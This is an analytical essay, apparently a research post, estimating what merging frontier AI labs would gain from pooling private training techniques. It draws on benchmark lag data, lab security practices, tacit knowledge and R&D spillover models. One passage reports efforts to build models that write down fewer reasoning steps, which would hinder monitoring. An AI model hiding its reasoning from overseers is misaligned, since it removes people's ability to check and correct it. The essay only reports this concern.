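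Even a perfectly measured developer term would include more than technique. Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly enough to cover high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a larger model and then distilling the larger model into what was left. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on carefully filtered text and text written by other models. The small models' totals leave out the compute used for those larger models. A rival that learned either method would still need a strong teacher, so the know-how alone would not give it the full 60x advantage.

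The 60x gaps are also among small models, while the merger question is about large ones. Experiments on small models take little compute, so a developer that wants a good score can tune one many times. Mertens and colleagues tested whether developers of larger models have lower multipliers. They found a large effect in that direction, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

A developer term is also an average over 30 months, whereas a private technique may give an advantage for only a few months. If a lab released models at a steady rate over the whole period and had a 4x advantage for six months, its term would correspond to a multiplier of only 4^(6/30), or about 1.3x, and the rest of the advantage would end up in the model terms. The researchers had too few models per company to estimate how developer terms changed over time.

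The data also leave out OpenAI's lead in reasoning models, the most important private advantage of the period. The researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked figures for the compute these models use when answering. With these models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the main factor. Most of the industry's work on reasoning came after March 2025, when the data end.

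The sample is also smaller than the number 809 suggests, because most models on the leaderboard are modified versions of other models and inherit their base model's compute. The researchers traced 770 of them to 211 base models. The main results held up when the researchers changed the shape of the curve, divided time into quarters, or used a different benchmark. The study is strong evidence that growing compute drove most of the progress up to early 2025, but much weaker evidence on how OpenAI's private techniques compare with Anthropic's.

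### How far apart the models are now

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which measured how many months the best open-weight models trail the best models overall. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

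Epoch AI's test favors the open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-draws of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference on the index was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points correspond to about seven months of progress.

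Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is largely a gap between China and the United States. In the same data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. In Epoch AI's view, the US lead on the index had stayed roughly steady over the years up to April 2026, though Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, had said the gap might be widening.

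*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

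The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

| Test | Follower | Lag |
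|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |

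By autumn the figures were similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months for open-weight models on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. In July, a joint test found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models on hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

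Public benchmarks probably make trailing labs look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train towards questions that anyone can download. CAISI found an example in two programming tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about 6 points. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points.

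Epoch AI notes another reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. Closed labs don't always release their best models, so outsiders compare the followers with the leaders' released models, which may be months behind their internal ones.

### How often the lead changes hands

The leading closed labs are much closer to each other than to their followers. By Epoch AI's scores, the record on the index passed between Google and OpenAI at least six times between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI took it back after 16, 23 and 14 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous record on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day, scored slightly higher.

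Some of these changes were tiny. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty in each score is several points, so a slightly different set of benchmarks might have kept Google ahead. The dates also reflect when companies chose to release their models, and a lab with a better model ready may hold it back until a competitor releases one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At 14 points a year, that 2-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra set a record in mathematics.

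When different labs lead in different subjects, the cause could be private technique, training data or how each lab chose to spend its compute. Anthropic, for example, sells a lot of coding assistance, so it has commercial reasons to collect more training data for software tasks.

### Why a score gap isn't a technique gap

Two labs with the same benchmark scores may have different private techniques. Suppose each has 100 units of compute. Lab A has a private training-data trick that doubles its effective compute, and Lab B has an optimiser trick that does the same. Both have 200 units of effective compute, so their scores are equal. If they could combine the tricks, each would get 400 units from its 100. If both had found the same trick, their scores would also be equal, but they would gain nothing from pooling. The close race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is therefore compatible with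 a large gain from pooling or with none.

A gap in scores between a leader and a follower doesn't directly measure technique either. Distillation narrows the gap, and compute widens it because the leader usually has more. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

Differences in hardware and distillation can hide the difference in technique, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, with techniques improving threefold and hardware growing somewhat more than threefold. The leader then has about 2.2 times (10^(4/12)) as much effective compute as a follower whose best model matches the frontier of four months ago. If the leader used ten times as much hardware, the follower must have got about 4.6 times as much out of each unit. If distillation made each unit 4 times as productive,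 the follower's techniques would be slightly better than the leader's.

Under the same assumptions, the leader's techniques are about 1.3 times better than the follower's if the lag is six months and about 1.9 times better if it is eight. The measured lags cover this whole range. If distillation saves only 2x, the leader's techniques would be worse even with an eight-month lag, which is possible but seems unlikely. More probably, the benchmarks overstate the follower's ability or the leader used less than ten times the compute for the model in question. Under these assumptions, private technique accounts for a small part of the gap between open and closed models, but the inputs are too uncertain for a precise figure.

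Scores follow training compute only loosely, judging by Epoch AI's published compute estimates. Epoch AI marks the two US figures as speculative.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

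xAI's Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 using about 86 times less compute. The 86x gap overstates Moonshot's advantage in technique, because Moonshot had six more months of published research to draw on and may have used other companies' outputs. xAI may also have used its chips badly. The scores are close enough that their order is uncertain.

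A lab whose models score lower can still lead on techniques that don't affect scores, such as methods for running models cheaply. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time. At advertised prices, a task cost $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Prices include profit margins, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers, but a 45-fold difference suggests that some of DeepSeek's cost-saving methods could be useful even to a lab with better models.

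### How fast techniques improve

Converting a lag in technique into a compute multiplier requires knowing how fast techniques improve. Estimates of that rate range from about 1.3x to more than 60x a year because they measure different things.

| What improves | Gain per year | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself | About 1.3x | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* |
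| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, mostly before mid-2023 | About 3x | Epoch AI's halving time of eight months |
| Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.5x | Calculated from Mertens and colleagues |
| Compute multipliers at frontier labs in early 2025 | About 4x | Amodei's guess |
| Smallest major developer's model above 15% on MMLU-Pro | At least 6x | Calculated from Mertens and colleagues |
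| Smallest model from any developer above 15% on MMLU-Pro | At least 60x | Calculated from Mertens and colleagues |

The shared gain of 7.5x, calculated from the MIT data, is measured between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, so it equals about 3.5x a year. But the researchers' estimate for the middle period is as high as for the last one, which would put all of the shared gain before mid-2024. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the sample. Over the whole period, it is about 2.2x among the 122 models from major developers and about 51x among the larger half of those models.

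The last two rows measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach a level already achieved. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and 8,000-fold once Mertens and colleagues included small ones, over at most 26 months. Catch-up is fast partly because a developer can distil a stronger model and aim its training data at the known benchmark. The measure also counts only the smallest model that passes, from a growing number of attempts. When efficiency varies 41-fold between models from one developer, the luckiest of several hundred will look very efficient even if the typical model hasn't improved.

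Labs at the frontier have no stronger model to copy. A commenter on the February post also distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress, and thinks catch-up progress is much faster today than it was a few years ago. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for predicting when a small company will match today's models, but they would greatly overstate how much a lead in technique helps one frontier lab over another.

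The main dispute about the lower estimates is over gains that appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data explain nearly all of the yearly gain that Epoch AI estimated. Both save more compute as models grow, so Epoch AI's method would have shown steady progress as labs trained bigger models, even without new inventions. Several other changes the researchers tested, including the rule for lowering the learning rate and the way of encoding word positions, together gave a gain of less than 1.5x.

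Critics replied that the experiments may have been too small to detect the benefits of techniques that help only in large runs. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the Epoch AI estimate, raised the same objection but agreed with the main point. Another commenter on the February post said the researchers had tested only a handful of techniques, and listed many that DeepSeek and Moonshot have since published, including Muon at about 2x. One of the researchers agreed that the later techniques matter, but said the team had set out to explain Epoch AI's estimate, which ends in 2023.

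Mertens and colleagues tested for the same effect by letting the benefit of compute differ between periods. The gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if newer techniques help large models more, but the difference was well within the statistical error.

An older comparison shows how hard it is to separate technique from data. Gopher, which DeepMind finished in 2020, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning, according to the commenter who listed the newer techniques. DeepMind may have had private methods worth more than two years of public research. But the February post's writer replied that DeepMind also had about 20 times as much text from books, and thinks better data could explain the result. A merged lab could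 pool either the methods or the books, but the books would count as data, not know-how.

The writer's own check uses nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a saving of about 600x in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, better use of the chips for 2.5x and better data for 8x. Excluding hardware, these gains multiply to 100x, or about 1.9x a year. The split is rough, and because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the estimate mostly leaves out techniques that only help large models.

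A rate of around 3x a year seems the most reasonable for comparing frontier labs, with 6x as a high estimate. A lab four months ahead of a rival in every technique would have a multiplier of about 1.4x at the 3x rate and about 1.8x at the 6x rate. A one-month lead would give a multiplier of 1.1x to 1.2x.

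## What keeps know-how from spreading

A lab that is a few months ahead in technique stays ahead only while rivals can't get the technique or can't use it. Employment law in California does little to slow rivals, and a lab can't take back a published paper. Labs therefore limit what their staff know. They also benefit from obstacles they didn't create, since a technique takes skill to apply and a lot of chips to test. More recently, they have kept some of their best models inside the company, where AI systems now do part of the research.

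### Need to know

When a lab compartmentalises its work, employees can see only the techniques their jobs require. The lab then loses less when someone leaves, steals or talks too freely, because few people know the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle of protecting algorithmic insights. They describe five security levels, each of which adds to the measures of the one below and should stop a stronger attacker. They illustrate the differences with a hypothetical Dr Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe performs with different data mixtures.

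| Level | Attacker the level should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | She opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a dishonest employee | A cleared colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | Noticeable loss of flexibility |
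| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | Likely to change how the lab operates |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people hand over the summary on a storage device | Severe limits on daily work |

At level 3, the lab gives each compartment a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and bans personal devices from AI research. Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on foreign travel, and a duty to report relationships that someone could use to pressure an employee. At level 5, the lab bars staff from working in more than one of the top compartments, ends remote work on the protected techniques, and may require some staff to live on site. To reach level 5, a company might need government help, which a state-run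 project would have from the start.

RAND describes these costs but gives no figures for lost work. The experts it consulted largely agreed on security levels 1 and 2. At higher levels, they generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded, soundproofed rooms essential against a foreign state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money. The rule against working in more than one compartment is especially awkward for AI labs, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

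A rough calculation shows why a lab in a close race might stop at level 2 or 3. If compartments slow its research by 10%, it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. To gain on its competitors, it has to delay them by more than that, and the delay only counts for techniques they would otherwise have picked up early. A lab that mainly fears a foreign intelligence service might accept the loss anyway.

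Compartments also limit what a departing employee can lawfully carry in her head. If a lab splits its recipe among six compartments and each employee works in only one, a rival that hires one of them needs at least five more recruits to learn the rest. Senior researchers who coordinate several compartments know more of the recipe, and rivals presumably want them most.

### What the labs have tightened

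OpenAI lets employees open only the projects they have clearance for, a practice it calls "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarizes a July 2025 Financial Times report. Staff developing o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company had also introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it gives no figure for the slowdown.

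Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described much looser controls to Reuters. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI tightly restricted access to a few flagship projects and left much of the rest open to its engineers.

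OpenAI has since restricted access further, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters source. It had good reasons. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from chat channels that were open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense race.

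OpenAI has also acted against suspected leaks. On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, and within weeks the company began to investigate the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then fired three safety researchers it suspected of giving an outside researcher information about model designs. The three deny sharing anything confidential, and the outsider denies being the source. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. One of the three says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, rivals will learn less through conversation, but outsiders will also hear less about safety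 problems.

In October Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It told employees they could share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak.

Evaluators who work with several labs could spread techniques much as chip and data suppliers can. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) says the labs feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The proposals under discussion were a rule that lab employees observe evaluators at work and a ban on evaluators working inside two labs at once. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions,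 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Less is publicly known about access inside Google. The reported changes there mostly concern DeepMind's publications and non-compete clauses. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about its AI technology on behalf of China. Compartmentalized access might have reduced the number of pages he could reach.

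### Skill that a document leaves out

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the classic study of why written instructions fail. Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that had tried to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody had succeeded using only articles and other written sources. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Contact with a well-informed go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some groups failed even with an experienced builder's help.

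In a 2001 paper on a measurement of sapphire crystals that Western physicists had struggled to repeat, Collins listed several reasons why such knowledge doesn't spread. A scientist sometimes deliberately keeps a trick to himself. Sometimes he doesn't realise that another scientist needs to be told something, and she doesn't know enough to ask. A visitor can also pick up an important habit from a host without either of them noticing. Because secrecy is only one of these reasons, a lab that wanted to share everything with a partner would still leave things out. For example, an engineer writing up a training run might not mention a software setting that everyone in her lab takes for granted.

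Meta's copy of GPT-3 is a well-documented example from AI. OpenAI had published GPT-3's main settings, and Meta had experienced engineers and nearly 1,000 modern chips, but its 2022 paper on OPT-175B still describes two difficult months of training. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Several times the loss shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved version of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They noticed that certain numbers in the model's last layer tended to spike when this happened, and learned to restart from a version saved before the spike. They also tried a different optimiser partway through, saw progress stall and switched back.

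Meta's engineers would not have learned from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper how to handle most of the problems they met in training OPT-175B. The model still nearly matched GPT-3, so missing skill made the run harder but did not prevent it. Meta also published its engineers' logbook, so later teams could read about problems that normally only a lab's own staff would know about.

The laser comparison has limits because each laboratory had to build its laser by hand, whereas an engineer can copy software exactly, along with every setting in it. A rival with the full code therefore gets much of the skill that a paper leaves out, provided its engineers can find their way around the code. OpenAI's shared repository was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a lab's own AI assistants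 may show compartmentalised information to employees who lack permission to see it. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer charged in October used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

### Chips to test it on

Even a rival that knows how a technique works and has the skill to use it gains nothing until it has tested the technique and trained a model with it. Suppose a lab tests each new technique at 1%, 3% and 10% of the compute of a full training run, and trains one model with the technique and one without it at each size. The tests use 2 × (1 + 3 + 10) = 28% of a full run. A technique with a 1.2x multiplier saves about 17% of a full run, so a lab that trains only one large model before the technique goes out of date uses more compute on the tests than it saves. A lab that trains four such models saves about 67% of a run after the same tests. A 2x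 technique saves 50% of each run, which is more than the tests use even if the lab trains only one model.

A lab with few chips may therefore ignore small tricks even if it knows about them. It can save compute by reusing models trained without the trick as a baseline for other tests, or by trusting a published result. But ten tricks that each give 1.2x would together give about 6x if they combined fully. Some of the leading labs' advantage may consist of improvements that a rival has heard about but lacks the compute to check.

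A rival that learns of a new architecture or optimiser also has to wait for its next training run to use it. If a lab starts a large run every six months, a technique that arrives at a random time waits three months on average for the next start. Training may take another three months, a length Epoch AI considers plausible, which brings the total to six, not counting any tests that delay the start. A post-training technique can improve an existing base model within weeks. This may partly explain why DeepSeek had a reasoning model ten weeks after o1, while DeepSeek's sparse attention took almost five months to appear in a Zhipu model. These two cases can't settle the question, since OpenAI's announcement also gave rivals a much stronger motive to hurry.

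A technique that works on one company's chips may not work on another's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. It had its own methods and staff, so the obstacle was most likely the chips and the software that runs on them.

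Compute gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much less protection from one another than from smaller companies, because each can test a promising idea at several scales within weeks. Secrecy and skill must therefore be the main barriers between them.

### Models that stay inside

Labs hide most of their models' reasoning text, but rivals still learn a lot from a public release. According to *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also joined forces against distillation in April 2026, which could encourage more limited releases.

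A lab can go further and not release the model at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

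The people Mills quotes, most of them unnamed, are worried about safety rather than trade secrets. Their employers could withhold a model for safety reasons alone, and competitors would still lose what they normally learn from a release. Labs do reveal some information about models they haven't released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. This showed rivals roughly how capable the model was, but not how Anthropic had trained it. When Buck wrote his post, Anthropic also had no plans to release its Claude Mythos model, but it had published test results one month after its staff began using the model.

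Failures can stay private longer than successes because they don't show up in products. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains in ability. A rival that didn't know this could have used a lot of compute finding out.

Some future models may write down less of their reasoning, which would leave anyone distilling them with little more than the final answers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to develop models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Researchers who object to such designs fear that people could no longer monitor the models.

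### Research by AI systems

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Both companies measured their own progress and sell the systems involved. Epoch AI judged in April that such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

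If AI systems keep taking over more of the research, fewer people may know about each discovery. AI agents don't chat with friends at rival labs or leave for a higher salary, and the lab can monitor everything they write. Suppose a lab's researchers find 50 useful tricks a year, 20 people know each one, and each of those people has a 5% chance of passing it on. Each trick then has a 64% chance of leaking, so about 32 leak and 18 stay private. If AI systems instead find 500 tricks and only two people read about each, the chance of a leak falls to just under 10%. About 49 tricks leak, more than before, but about 450 stay private.

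These numbers are invented, and they leave out ways automation could help rivals. An agent's work is all text and code, so there is a written record of things a human researcher might only remember. Someone who broke into the lab's systems, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI, could take years of results at once and sort through them with their own AI agents. Automating research may therefore reduce what a lab loses through gossip but increase what it could lose in a single theft.

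### Will the leader close up?

Buck expects the leading lab to become more opaque once AI systems greatly speed up its research. A lab confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model, and it can use that model to improve the next one. He also expects companies to sell more finished products, such as research assistants and coding tools, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does.

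For now, competition pushes companies the other way, toward releasing new models quickly. Labs also need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. But a lab can sell last year's model and keep the newest one for research. The models that employees described to Mills suggest that some of this is already happening, although mainly for safety reasons.

Outside pressure could also keep the leader more open. California requires AI companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, and Buck thinks regulation and employees' demands could lead to more disclosure after a visible accident. But these disclosures cover risks more than training methods, and the labs have fought to keep their architectures out of them.

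Rivals will automate their research too, so they may rediscover a technique sooner, but that alone might not preserve the balance. If AI systems raised the yearly improvement in techniques from threefold to thirtyfold, a four-month lead would give an advantage of about 3.1x instead of 1.4x. Rivals who halved their lag to two months would still be behind by about 1.8x. They would have to cut the lag to about 1.3 months to bring the gap back to 1.4x.

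## What merging the labs would add

A lab that merged with its rivals would gain whichever of their techniques it doesn't already use. The gain is small if techniques already reach rivals within months, but could be large if labs keep them to themselves for years. Economists have a simple way to calculate this gain, because some research also spreads between competitors in other industries.

### Research that leaks

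The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two manufacturers make the same product, and each does research that lowers the cost of making a unit. Manufacturer i's unit cost is

A − xᵢ − b·xⱼ

Here A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the saving from the manufacturer's own research, xⱼ is the saving from its competitor's research, and b is the spillover rate. If b is 0.3 and the competitor's research saves it $10 a unit, the manufacturer saves $3 a unit without paying for that research.

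By the same logic, an AI lab's effective research is its own research plus b times that of its rivals. If n labs each do one unit of research, each has the benefit of 1 + b(n − 1) units. If they merged and shared everything, each would have the benefit of n units, so full sharing multiplies effective research by

n / (1 + b(n − 1))

| Spillover rate b | Effective research of each of three labs before merging | Gain from full sharing, three labs | Gain from full sharing, five labs |
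|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0x | 5.0x |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.15x | 1.19x |

However many labs join, the gain stays below 1/b. At b = 0.5, even twenty labs would not quite double their effective research.

The study of IT workers that found a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 covered only hiring at ordinary companies, so it is a poor guide to b for frontier labs. A rough alternative is to estimate b from the lag between labs. If a technique stays useful for T months and rivals have it after L months, they benefit from it for T − L months, and b is about 1 − L/T. With a useful life of one year and a lag of four months, b is about 0.67, and three labs would gain about 1.3x from full sharing. With a life of two years and a lag of one year, b is 0.5 and the gain is 1.5x. This method also counts techniques that rivals rediscovered themselves, because labs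 gain nothing from pooling what they all have.

The formula overstates what merging would add, because it sums the labs' research as if none of it overlapped. Suppose three labs each run 100 experiments, of which 40 are the same at every lab and 60 are unique to that lab. Together they know the results of 40 + 3 × 60 = 220 different experiments, not 300. Even if nothing had leaked before, sharing would multiply each lab's knowledge by 2.2 instead of 3.

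Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, used a model with diminishing returns to the combined effort. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013), in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, write the saving in that model as

√((yᵢ + b·yⱼ) / γ)

where y is each company's research spending and γ sets how expensive progress is. A company that spends four times as much only doubles its saving. The gains for three labs then shrink to the square roots of those in the table, which are about 1.7x at b = 0, 1.2x at b = 0.5 and 1.07x at b = 0.8.

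Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, compared the two models and questioned whether the 1988 one is valid when spillovers are large. Spillovers between AI labs seem to be large, so the smaller estimate of the gains is probably more reliable.

### Sharing without merging

A government could order labs to share their techniques but leave them as separate companies. Kamien and colleagues found that this can backfire. In their model, when companies pool their research but still set their own research budgets, technology improves less than it would without any sharing. Each company does less research because it gets the others' results anyway and its own results help its competitors. Consumers and producers together do best in most cases when the companies also decide jointly how much research to do.

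The 1988 formulas show a similar pattern. The table below applies them to an invented market with two companies. In the paper's notation, a − A is 1, and the slope of demand times the research cost parameter is 2.

| Arrangement | Research by each company | Cut in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, with b = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Full sharing, joint research budget, still competing for customers | 0.40 | 0.80 |
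| Complete merger | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the companies share all their research but set separate budgets, each cuts its research by nearly half, and costs fall slightly less than when only a fifth of the research leaked. With a joint budget, costs fall much further. A complete merger cuts costs most, but the merged company sells less than two companies that share research and compete for customers.

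Companies might also set their research budgets together without sharing any more know-how than before. In the 1988 model, they then do more research than they would separately only if b is above 0.5. A company's research helps its competitor by lowering the competitor's costs, but hurts it by lowering the company's own costs. When b is below 0.5, the harm is greater, so two companies that decide together do less research. In the same invented market, deciding together cuts each company's research from 0.26 to 0.16 if b is 0.2, and raises it from 0.18 to 0.31 if b is 0.8.

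Burr and colleagues found that companies gain most from such an agreement when b is zero, nothing when it is exactly 0.5, and a lot again when it is close to 1. At low spillover rates, companies can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does research only to keep up and all would earn more if none did any. Customers benefit from that race. Labs with well-kept secrets might therefore want to merge mainly to stop outspending one another. A government that merged them to stay ahead of China would instead want high research spending, and would presumably set the budget itself.

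Merging two companies doesn't automatically raise b to 1. In a correction published under the same title as their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) say that b = 1 stands for perfect communication and use of the results, for example in integrated laboratories. How close a group of companies gets to that depends on how they organise themselves. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, add that using another company's research costs money, because a company has to do its own research to understand it. This cost lowers the effective spillover rate and weakens the case for joint ventures, even when the members share all their information.

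### Adding the lag

The spillover model has no dates in it, so it can't distinguish a secret that lasts two months from one that lasts a year. A simple lag model can. It is home-made, not taken from the literature, and needs three numbers:

- G is the factor by which new techniques multiply effective compute each year.
- L is the lag in years, after which a technique has reached all the partners.
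- m is the share of the partners' combined private techniques that a given lab doesn't have.

Techniques older than L have already spread, so only the newer ones are still private. Together they multiply effective compute by G^L. The lab already has some of them, so pooling the rest multiplies its effective compute by

G^(mL)

If three equal labs had no private techniques in common, each would have a third of the total and lack the other two thirds, so m would be 2/3. Labs often work on the same problems, so some of their secrets will overlap, and 0.5 is a reasonable guess for m. With G = 3 and a lag of four months, the gain from merging is 3^(0.5 × 1/3), or about 1.2x. Labs get the same gain from two months of developing new techniques.

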